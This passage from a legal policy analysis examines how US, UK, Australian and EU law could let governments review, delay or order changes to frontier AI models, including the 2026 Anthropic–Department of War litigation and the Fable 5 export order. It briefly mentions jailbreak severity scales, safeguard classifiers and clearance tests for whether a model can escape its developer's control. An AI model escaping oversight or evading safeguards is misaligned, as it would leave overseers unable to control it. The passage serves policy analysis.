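The United States took a different approach in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). Telephone companies must build networks that allow lawful wiretaps, but police and other agencies cannot use the law to require "any specific design of equipment" or forbid a company to adopt a feature. Industry bodies write technical standards, and a company that follows them is considered compliant. If an agency thinks a standard is inadequate, it can complain to the Federal Communications Commission, a separate regulator. CALEA does not require a telephone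 company to decrypt messages unless the company supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it.

For AI models, CALEA supports orders that require a result and leave the method to the developer. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could serve as the industry standard, and an independent body could hear complaints that it was too weak. However, a system can meet a standard and still be insecure. CALEA required wiretap systems to be accessible to the police, but compliance did not make them secure against anyone else. In November 2024, US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

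### Chemicals and medical software

Outside surveillance, some governments already review products for safety before sale. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making or importing a new chemical. Small research quantities and some other cases are exempt. The agency can extend the review by up to 90 days.

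Before 2016, a company could go ahead if the EPA had not acted by the end of the 90-day waiting period. Congress then turned this notice requirement into a full clearance requirement, under which the agency must make a finding on the chemical's risk before the company can go ahead. If the agency misses the deadline, as it often does, the company gets its fee back but has to keep waiting.

An AI law with a review period also needs to say whether a developer can release a model if officials haven't responded by the deadline. If it can, as under the encryption rules, officials have a reason to work quickly, but a dangerous model could get through because the office was short of staff. If the developer has to wait for a response, a backlog could keep safe models off the market for months. For most models, the encryption rule seems better, as long as officials can issue a temporary order, with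 reasons, when a test finds a serious problem.

The chemical notices also tended to contain little evidence. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15 per cent included health or safety test data, because companies had to submit existing data but did not have to produce new data. The EU's early notice of a training run has a similar weakness, and unlike the chemical, the model does not yet exist when the company describes it.

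For medical devices that keep changing, the FDA can approve planned changes in advance. Since December 2022, it has had explicit legal authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how the changes could affect patients. It can then make those changes without a new application, but it needs new approval for most significant changes outside the plan.

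Suppose a company sells AI software that flags possible strokes in brain scans. Its plan might let it retrain the software on scans from new hospitals and release each new version that finds at least 92 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans, without more false alarms. The company could immediately release a version that finds 93 per cent and meets the false-alarm condition, but not one that finds 90 per cent, even if that version is better at something else.

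A similar plan could have covered Anthropic's August update to Fable 5, which sent far fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Anthropic could have released the update immediately if the safeguards still blocked a set share of dangerous requests in an agreed test. Such plans would best suit changes to classifiers and access settings, rather than further training. Stroke software has one intended use, but further training of a general-purpose model can change its behaviour in ways that the agreed tests do not measure.

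### Conditions that recur

The table compares the two British notices, the Australian technical capability notice and orders under the All Writs Act.

| Condition | All Writs Act | UK technical capability notice | Australian technical capability notice | UK notification notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | One of three factors | Required | Considered as part of proportionality | Required |
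| Proportionality | No unreasonable burden | Required | Required | Required |
| Technical feasibility | Part of the burden | Minister must consider it | Required | Not listed |
| Consultation | Company can object in court | Before the notice | Normally 28 days | Before the notice |
| Cost recovery | Usual, at a reasonable rate | Some contribution required | Normally no profit and no loss | Cost considered, but no payment in the section |
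| Independent approval | Judge | Judicial Commissioner | Second minister, but no judge | None |
| Time limit | Set by the court, if at all | Two years unless renewed | Up to 12 months at a time | None in the section |

The notification notice has fewer conditions because reporting a change is much less intrusive for the operator than rebuilding a service. AI legislation could follow the same pattern, with a simple duty to notify and stronger protections for any order to alter a model.

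By these standards, the June order against Fable 5 lacked a time limit and, as far as is publicly known, independent approval. The FRONTIER Act would add a time limit but not independent approval. In an emergency, a court or commissioner could review an order within a few days after it takes effect rather than beforehand.

### Where the comparison fails

An interception order usually weakens a product's security so that investigators can get in, and criminals may exploit the same weakness. An order to add a safeguard to an AI model should make misuse harder, so Apple's strongest objection in 2016, that the requested tool would endanger other customers, does not apply to most of the orders discussed for AI.

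The case for government payment is stronger for surveillance help than for model repairs. Governments pay for help with surveillance because the company is doing work for the police. A developer that repairs a dangerous model is dealing with a risk from its own product, and chemical and drug companies normally pay for their own safety work. Reimbursement makes more sense when officials ask a developer for something extra, such as computing power for government research.

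Secrecy is also harder to justify. A suspect who learns of a wiretap may stop using the phone, but users of an AI model generally benefit from knowing that it has a new restriction. Officials may need to withhold the details of a jailbreak until the developer fixes it, but that justifies a short delay in disclosure, not a permanent ban.

Some AI orders would still be much closer to the Apple cases. An order to store users' conversations or check their identity could prevent misuse but also create a collection of private data that someone could steal. A classifier that stops attackers from finding software flaws may also stop people trying to fix them. A government could also order a developer to remove a safeguard, for instance so that government agencies could use the model for a task it refuses. The Australian ban on systemic weaknesses would be worth copying almost word for word to cover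 that kind of order.

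## Statutory authority and constitutional limits in the United States

Congress has given federal officials fairly broad powers to collect information from companies that matter to national defence. It has not clearly authorised them to block the release of an AI model until they approve it, or to order a developer to change a model. Even if Congress passed such a law, a developer could argue that it restricted speech or took trade secrets without payment. Those arguments are weak against a requirement to notify the government confidentially, and much stronger against an order to change what a model says about politics.

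### The Defense Production Act

President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement depended on the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports and records needed to administer the Act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under this section requiring quarterly reports from companies planning training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's order.

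Section 705 could probably support a similar notice duty today. The government buys AI models for its armed forces and has to defend against models used by others, so it has a reason to ask who is training one and how well the company protects the weights. The section is a weaker basis for a notice duty meant mainly to protect consumers, because the information has to serve the purposes of the Act. Section 705 also gives officials no power to delay a release while they read the notice.

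Under section 101 of the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and fill it before its other orders. Because this is a power to buy, officials could use it to get a model for the army, but not to decide which version the developer sells to everyone else. Section 101 also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, but he can control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if it is scarce and the country's defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. Computing power might be scarce enough, but it is hard to call a finished model scarce when the usual worry is that too many people can get it.

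Nobody has tested whether a priority order can force a change to a model, though the government has threatened to try. In February 2026 Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), warned the company that he might use the Act to compel it to supply Claude without those limits.

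The government could have argued that it wanted the same product on different terms. But Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have replied that its usage policy was a term of sale and that a retrained model would be a new product. The second argument seems stronger, because a power to put one customer ahead of another does not obviously include a power to redesign the goods. The government would have an even weaker claim if it wanted to add a safeguard to the public version, because it would not be buying that version.

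Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so a permanent system of notices would need a more stable basis.

### A clearance rule without a new statute

If the Commerce Department cited the Defense Production Act to require its approval before anyone released a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a developer challenging the rule would probably rely first on the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from moving electricity generation away from coal. The justices were suspicious partly because the agency had claimed a large new power under a little-used section of an old statute, and partly because Congress had considered similar programmes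 and not adopted them.

The hypothetical rule has the same problems. It would put a leading industry under a licensing system based on a 1950 law while several bills to create such a system were still pending in Congress. Mark and Scher note that emergency powers might let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, but routine clearance is meant to operate long before one.

The government might reply that courts should apply the major questions doctrine less strictly to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh supported that view in a 2025 concurrence. But in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind many sanctions, did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine even though the case concerned foreign trade. A clearance rule for domestic releases would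 be further from foreign affairs than a tariff.

Agencies have also lost an advantage in smaller disputes. Under the 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's view persuasive, especially if it is long-standing and consistent.

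*Loper Bright* matters for modest measures that might not count as major questions. For example, officials might claim that a power to demand "reports" includes a power to demand access to the model for testing. Before 2024, a court might have accepted this interpretation as reasonable. Now a court would ask whether it is the best interpretation, and "report" usually means a document. *Loper Bright* also weakens an agency's position when it changes its interpretation of a statute, as the Commerce Department apparently did about remote access when it restricted Fable 5.

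Congress can avoid most of these problems by stating explicitly which powers an agency has. *Loper Bright* still allows Congress to give an agency discretion, for instance to update a compute threshold or decide which tests count. The FRONTIER Act's power to suspend models is explicit, so neither case would be much of an obstacle to that power.

### State laws and federal attempts to displace them

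States have a general power to protect health and safety, so California could pass SB 53 without permission from Congress. But a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can reserve an entire subject for federal regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress by signing an executive order in December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called on the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace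 state ones, and on the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law on deceptive practices overrides state rules that make models alter truthful answers.

The order does not cancel any state law, because an executive order cannot override a state statute unless Congress has given the president that power. The Federal Communications Commission could override state laws by rule, but only within the authority Congress gave it over communications. It would have to persuade a court that this authority covers training a language model, without *Chevron* deference and shortly after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws.

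The task force could also argue that a state law interferes with commerce between states. This argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. The Court held that the law was not invalid merely because most of the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 looks safer than the pork law in one respect, since a company can publish one safety report and send it to several states. A state order to retrain a model would be more vulnerable. Developers usually offer the same model across the country, and no single version could comply if California and Texas demanded opposite changes. An order to block access only within California would cause less conflict.

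The Senate draft and the FRONTIER Act would both displace some state laws. Until Congress passes one of them, the duties under state law to publish and report remain in place.

### Code, weights and answers

The First Amendment bars both the federal government and the states from abridging "the freedom of speech". A developer that relies on it has to show that what the government is regulating counts as speech. The developer's case is stronger if it can also show that the government is regulating the content of that speech and not merely what a machine does.

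The earliest cases on code concerned encryption. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed with him that source code can be expression because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code, but added that judges should consider what the code does.

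The most useful precedent for the government is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock discs. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden much more speech than necessary. A rule aimed at content usually faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive way to serve it.

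Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. Researchers can read an algorithm and learn from it, but people don't read weights to learn what their author thinks. The distinction is sensible, though it may not cover every case. A university that publishes weights with a paper so that others can check its results would have a better claim to protection than a company that uploads them to attract customers.

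Courts have not settled whether a model's answers, which resemble speech, count as speech under the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media company expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show. The Court did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a concurrence whether a company is still expressing itself if it leaves such judgements to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

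Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects text that people use a model to create, even though the model itself has no rights. A novelist who uses a model to draft a chapter is speaking, and a rule that took the model away would affect her. Courts will therefore probably find some speech in most disputes over frontier models, and the result will depend more on why the government acted than on whether speech is involved. If officials hold back a model because it can break into computers unaided, their reason concerns its function, as in *Corley*, but a concern that it explains how to grow a pathogen is much closer to content.

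### Notice as compelled speech

A developer challenging a duty to notify would object that it compels speech, not that it restricts speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require lawyers to include purely factual and uncontroversial information about their fees in advertisements, as long as the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome. The Court declined to apply this lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) to a California law that required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to tell patients about free or low-cost services, including abortion.

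The closest precedent for AI reporting requirements is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made the companies state opinions on controversial subjects.

Most of what regulators want from AI developers is more factual than the content-moderation reports that X challenged in California. Compute estimates and test results, for example, should survive a First Amendment challenge fairly easily. SB 53 also requires assessments of catastrophic risk, on which experts disagree sharply, and a company could argue, as X did, that it is being made to state controversial opinions. California would answer that each company is assessing the safety of its own product and doesn't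 have to adopt the state's view. That is a good answer, but courts also disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends beyond advertising, so the public reports carry some legal risk.

Notice requirements are safer from First Amendment challenges when the notices go only to officials. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment manager's First Amendment claim against having to disclose its holdings to the SEC. But in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit objected to a law that made companies assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the reports went to the state on request and not to the public. A requirement to report whether a model could help with a cyberattack would be easier to defend than a requirement to report whether its political answers were harmful.

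### Clearance as prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. The standard case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court allowed such a system only with three safeguards: the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any restraint before the court's decision must be brief, and the decision must come promptly.

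An AI law modeled on *Freedman* might give an agency 30 days to test a model and a few more to either allow the release or ask a judge to stop it. Anthropic's draft bill has the most important of these features, since it requires the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge before halting a model. The FRONTIER Act is further from *Freedman* because the Secretary could suspend a model first and leave the developer to challenge the order.

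The FRONTIER Act may still be constitutional. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in parks without the safeguards *Freedman* requires, because officials did not consider what the speakers planned to say. The city still needed clear standards and court review. A clearance rule based on whether a model can carry out attacks or escape its developer's control might be treated the same way. A rule that examined a model's answers for dangerous information would probably need the full *Freedman* safeguards. The secret framework under Executive Order 14409 would fail even the *Thomas* test if it became compulsory, because developers could not know the standards.

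Mark and Scher are fairly confident that approval rules with proper procedures would survive a court challenge. They think the government would have a much harder time classifying AI research. To stop a scientist from publishing a paper on a training method, it would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Following *Freedman* by providing a prompt hearing would not help a government that lacks this evidence.

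### Orders to change a model

Some changes barely involve speech. An order to encrypt the weights, or to isolate the computers a company uses to test its agents, concerns security. An identity check burdens users who want to ask questions anonymously, but it does not alter the answers.

A classifier that blocks help with weapons restricts answers because of their content. The government could cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even when that speech was meant for peaceful purposes. Preventing mass casualties is clearly a compelling interest. The developer's better objection is that the order blocks too much. If a stricter setting stops thousands of harmless requests for each extra harmful one, as in the earlier example, a court would want to know why a narrower filter was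 not enough, and the measured error rates could become the main evidence in the case.

An order that changes a model's opinions would be the hardest to defend. Developers train their models to follow particular values and manners, and some publish the principles they use. These decisions resemble the editorial choices in *Moody*, where the Court said that the government may not interfere with private speech to correct what it sees as an ideological imbalance. Officials who ordered a developer to make its model more favourable to nuclear power would be choosing a viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost never allows. An order to remove an answer about how to steal nuclear material would be easier to defend, although an engineer might use the same kind of further training to make both changes.

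### Trade secrets in the government's hands

A developer that files a detailed report gives officials information that competitors would want. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data to register its pesticides, and the agency could publish some of the data and use them to assess other companies' products.

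The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data later could be a taking. After 1978, companies had notice that the agency might use or disclose their data. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted then, because it knew the conditions and accepted them in return for permission to sell. A successful claim normally leads to compensation rather than an order stopping the disclosure.

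An AI statute should say in advance which parts of a notice officials may publish or share. If the statute guarantees that a description of the training data will stay secret and the agency later gives it to a competitor, the developer will have a strong claim. A developer could also have a strong claim if officials used its confidential tests to judge another company's model. The confidentiality conditions in Executive Order 14409 give developers that take part in reviews under the order good reason to expect secrecy.

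A warning in the statute may not always be enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court said that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit that the government can exchange for property, and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. An agency would want a court to treat a frontier model more like a pesticide. In 2002, a federal appeals court also struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. xAI made a similar property argument, along with a free speech claim, when it sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Test results are probably safer to publish than training recipes, because the public learns more about danger from them and competitors learn less about how to copy the model.

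### Anthropic v. Department of War

The main court fight between a frontier developer and the US government in 2026 concerned limits on the use of Claude that the government wanted Anthropic to remove. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises both positions. Anthropic said that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defense department said that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools could safely do.

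Anthropic's limits on military use had been in its contracts from the start. In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded a new clause allowing "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause and threatened otherwise to declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

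Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two procurement laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, in California and Washington, and the courts disagreed.

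In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. One of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She held that an American company openly insisting on contract terms did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and "ideology", and the department's four-page justification cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, a senior official emailed Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government remained free to choose another supplier, but its actions went much further.

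The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to do certain tasks, whatever the company's motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority also rejected the free speech claim. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that, in the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its opinions on AI policy.

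The difference between the statutes explains much of the disagreement, but the judges also saw the risk differently. Katsas thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" because Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through training. Lin found that the two limits on military use were purely contractual. She also found that Anthropic could not alter, monitor or shut down a model once the department had deployed it, and that the department tested each new version before use. Her findings largely rule out remote sabotage. They give less assurance that the department would notice if a new version refused more often than the last, since tests can miss rare refusals.

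Her account of the retaliation evidence is more convincing for the sweeping measures. A refusal to sign a contract explains why the department would stop buying Claude, but not why a contractor that supplies the army with boots should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic similarly argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

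On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction in California was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the wider bans remain blocked.

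The Washington ruling gives the government a way to press for changes without any of the powers discussed above. A developer that wants military contracts may have to train its models as the Department of War wishes, and the department need not show that the change makes anyone safer. If Congress passes a safety law, another agency might order a developer to train its model to refuse certain tasks, and the ruling could let the department treat that training as manipulation. The law should bar federal agencies from excluding a developer because of a safeguard that another agency requires.

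## Procedure, appeal and judicial review

Anthropic could challenge its supply-chain designations in two federal courts, and it won in one. The export-control order against Fable 5 would have been harder to fight, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the rules on how agencies make decisions and how courts review those decisions. European and British law give companies clearer rights, but the courts there can take months or years to rule.

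### Ordinary review in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs most federal agencies. According to *The National Security Administrative State* (Donohue, 2026), Congress wanted the Act to keep the country from becoming authoritarian while leaving the government able to defend itself. The Act therefore has exceptions for military authority and foreign affairs. These exceptions matter more now because far more federal agencies deal with security threats than in 1946.

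Where the APA applies in full, an agency must normally warn a company in writing before withdrawing a licence and give it a chance to fix the problem. The agency can skip this step if the company broke the rules deliberately or if public safety requires it. Once the agency has made a final decision with legal consequences, the company can sue. The court examines the evidence the agency had at the time and sets the decision aside if it was unlawful, or if it was arbitrary and capricious.

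To pass the arbitrary-and-capricious test, an agency has to consider the relevant evidence and explain its choice. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for dropping a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without explaining why it didn't simply require airbags. An agency also cannot defend its decision in court with reasons it thought of later.

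The order of 12 June would probably have failed this test. It was a final decision as soon as it took effect, and by Anthropic's account, which R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* repeats, the letter gave no specific national security rationale. A judge would have wanted to see the evaluation that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later mentioned to Congress, and would have asked why the order covered every foreign national but no other models, when Anthropic says others could do the same things. Without good answers, the judge could have cancelled the order or sent it back to the department for a better explanation.

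### The export-control exemption

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the APA's rules on public comment, hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions concerning penalties. The Commerce Department must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, so a developer could demand a hearing if it defied a letter but not if it complied. Few companies would try this, because wilful defiance is also a crime.

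The department's own appeal process would have been little use to Anthropic. A company directly harmed by a BIS decision can generally appeal to the Under Secretary within 45 days, but the decision normally stays in force during the appeal. The Under Secretary, Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter from his own superior, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic could also have applied for licences, but the department allows up to 90 days to resolve an application. Moloney (2025) finds similar faults in the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally cannot receive controlled American exports. Listings often lack transparency, involve long delays and receive little judicial review.

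A company can still ask a court to rule that the department acted ultra vires, or beyond its legal powers. The leading recent case is the D.C. Circuit's *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). FedEx had paid $870,000 in two settlements over packages it carried without the required export licences. It then challenged the department's position that a courier could be liable for aiding an illegal export without knowing about it. The court ruled against FedEx because an ultra vires claim requires the agency to have plainly exceeded a limit set by Congress, and an ordinary legal mistake is not enough.

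Eleven days later, in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit applied this test again, to a textile company in Xinjiang that the department had put on the Entity List over forced labour. The court refused the company an injunction and gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign policy and national security. It compared an ultra vires claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. The Supreme Court repeated the comparison in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

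These rulings weaken several arguments against the Fable 5 order. The D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules can support an ultra vires claim, so it may not help challengers that Lutnick cited a BIS rule on military intelligence users in particular countries, which hardly fits a worldwide ban. Critics also infer from the pending Remote Access Security Act that BIS had no power over remote access, but the judges rejected a similar argument that the textile company made from a pending bill. Even if answering a prompt is not an export, a court might treat the department's contrary view as an ordinary mistake.

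The best statutory argument is probably the House members' argument that section 4817 requires consultation and public notice, since the ultra vires test depends on a specific command from Congress. Anthropic would still have had to show that the command clearly applied to a letter to one company. The end of *Chevron* deference would not have helped Anthropic much. The D.C. Circuit had already described ultra vires review as harder for challengers than *Chevron*, because Congress had withdrawn ordinary review.

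### Constitutional claims and secret evidence

The exemption leaves constitutional claims open. Anthropic could have argued that the export order was retaliation for its dispute with the Department of War, an argument that succeeded in California against the supply-chain designation. The evidence of retaliation is weaker for the export order. Rozenshtein notes that Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, but Hegseth did not issue it, and the published extracts of Lutnick's letter contain no attack on Anthropic's opinions.

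Anthropic might have had a better claim under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Although the law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, the court held that the company should have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it.

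The government would reply that nobody has a constitutional right to export. That argument is weaker when applied to Anthropic's customers and staff inside the United States. Officials might also argue that their verbal account of the bypass gave Anthropic enough information. Even if Anthropic had won a procedural claim, it would have gained only a fairer hearing, and the department could then have made the same decision again.

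*Ralls* did not require officials to hand over classified evidence. American judges can read such evidence privately, and some laws provide for this, including the procurement law behind the Washington case. That law also let Anthropic go directly to an appeals court. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) shows that the court scheduled argument for 19 May. The court ruled on 25 September, 206 days after the designation, so even a route designed for security cases can be slow.

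### Legion's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the Fable 5 order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for litigators, filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after the letter. The company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

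Anthropic had reason to leave the lawsuit to someone else, because it was negotiating with the department and would need the same officials' goodwill for later models. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", while an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was "grateful to the administration" for working on a solution.

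Legion first had to show standing, meaning that the order had harmed it and that a court could remedy the harm. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion also employed Canadian developers whom the order directly shut out. Its American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, and the government could have blamed Anthropic for that loss. But in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the approval of emissions rules for carmakers because the rules were likely to reduce fuel sales. Legion's link to the order was at least as close, so it probably had standing.

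To get a preliminary injunction, Legion would have had to show that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of interests and the public interest favoured it. Its argument on harm was good, because competitors keep advancing while a company is without its main tool, and an ultra vires claim can win an injunction but not compensation. Its case was weakest on the likelihood of winning, because of the two D.C. Circuit rulings. Lack of time was less of an obstacle, since a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day of a request, usually for up to 14 days.

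The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

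If Legion had continued, the government would probably have called the case moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to settle. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back on the evidence they then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the officials might do the same thing again. Lutnick's letter of 30 June would have helped Legion because it expressly reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties but always end too soon for a court to decide. An 18-day order is short enough, but Legion would have had to show that it was likely to face another.

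### When a request becomes a threat

OpenAI would have had even less to challenge when it postponed the public launch of GPT-5.6. Officials had made a request, so there was no final decision for a court to overturn. The APA also does not apply to the president personally. OpenAI would have had to prove that the request was really a threat.

The Supreme Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that unofficial threats can be unconstitutional censorship. A Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done about the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but a distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The publishers brought the case, so the person who receives a threat does not have to be the one who sues.

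In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials can try to persuade a company, but they can't threaten it to suppress somebody's speech. To tell persuasion from threats, courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

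The government clearly had power over OpenAI. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out that the government set up voluntary review at almost the same time as it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Sam Altman's public regret also suggests that OpenAI felt pressure. But there is no public evidence that an official mentioned a penalty, so a coercion claim would probably have failed. The claim would have been much stronger if someone had warned OpenAI that launching on schedule would bring a letter like the one Anthropic received.

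Even with such a warning, OpenAI would have needed to show that officials were targeting speech, but the government would have said it was worried about hacking. Outside free speech and a few other constitutional rights, the law offers less protection against informal pressure.

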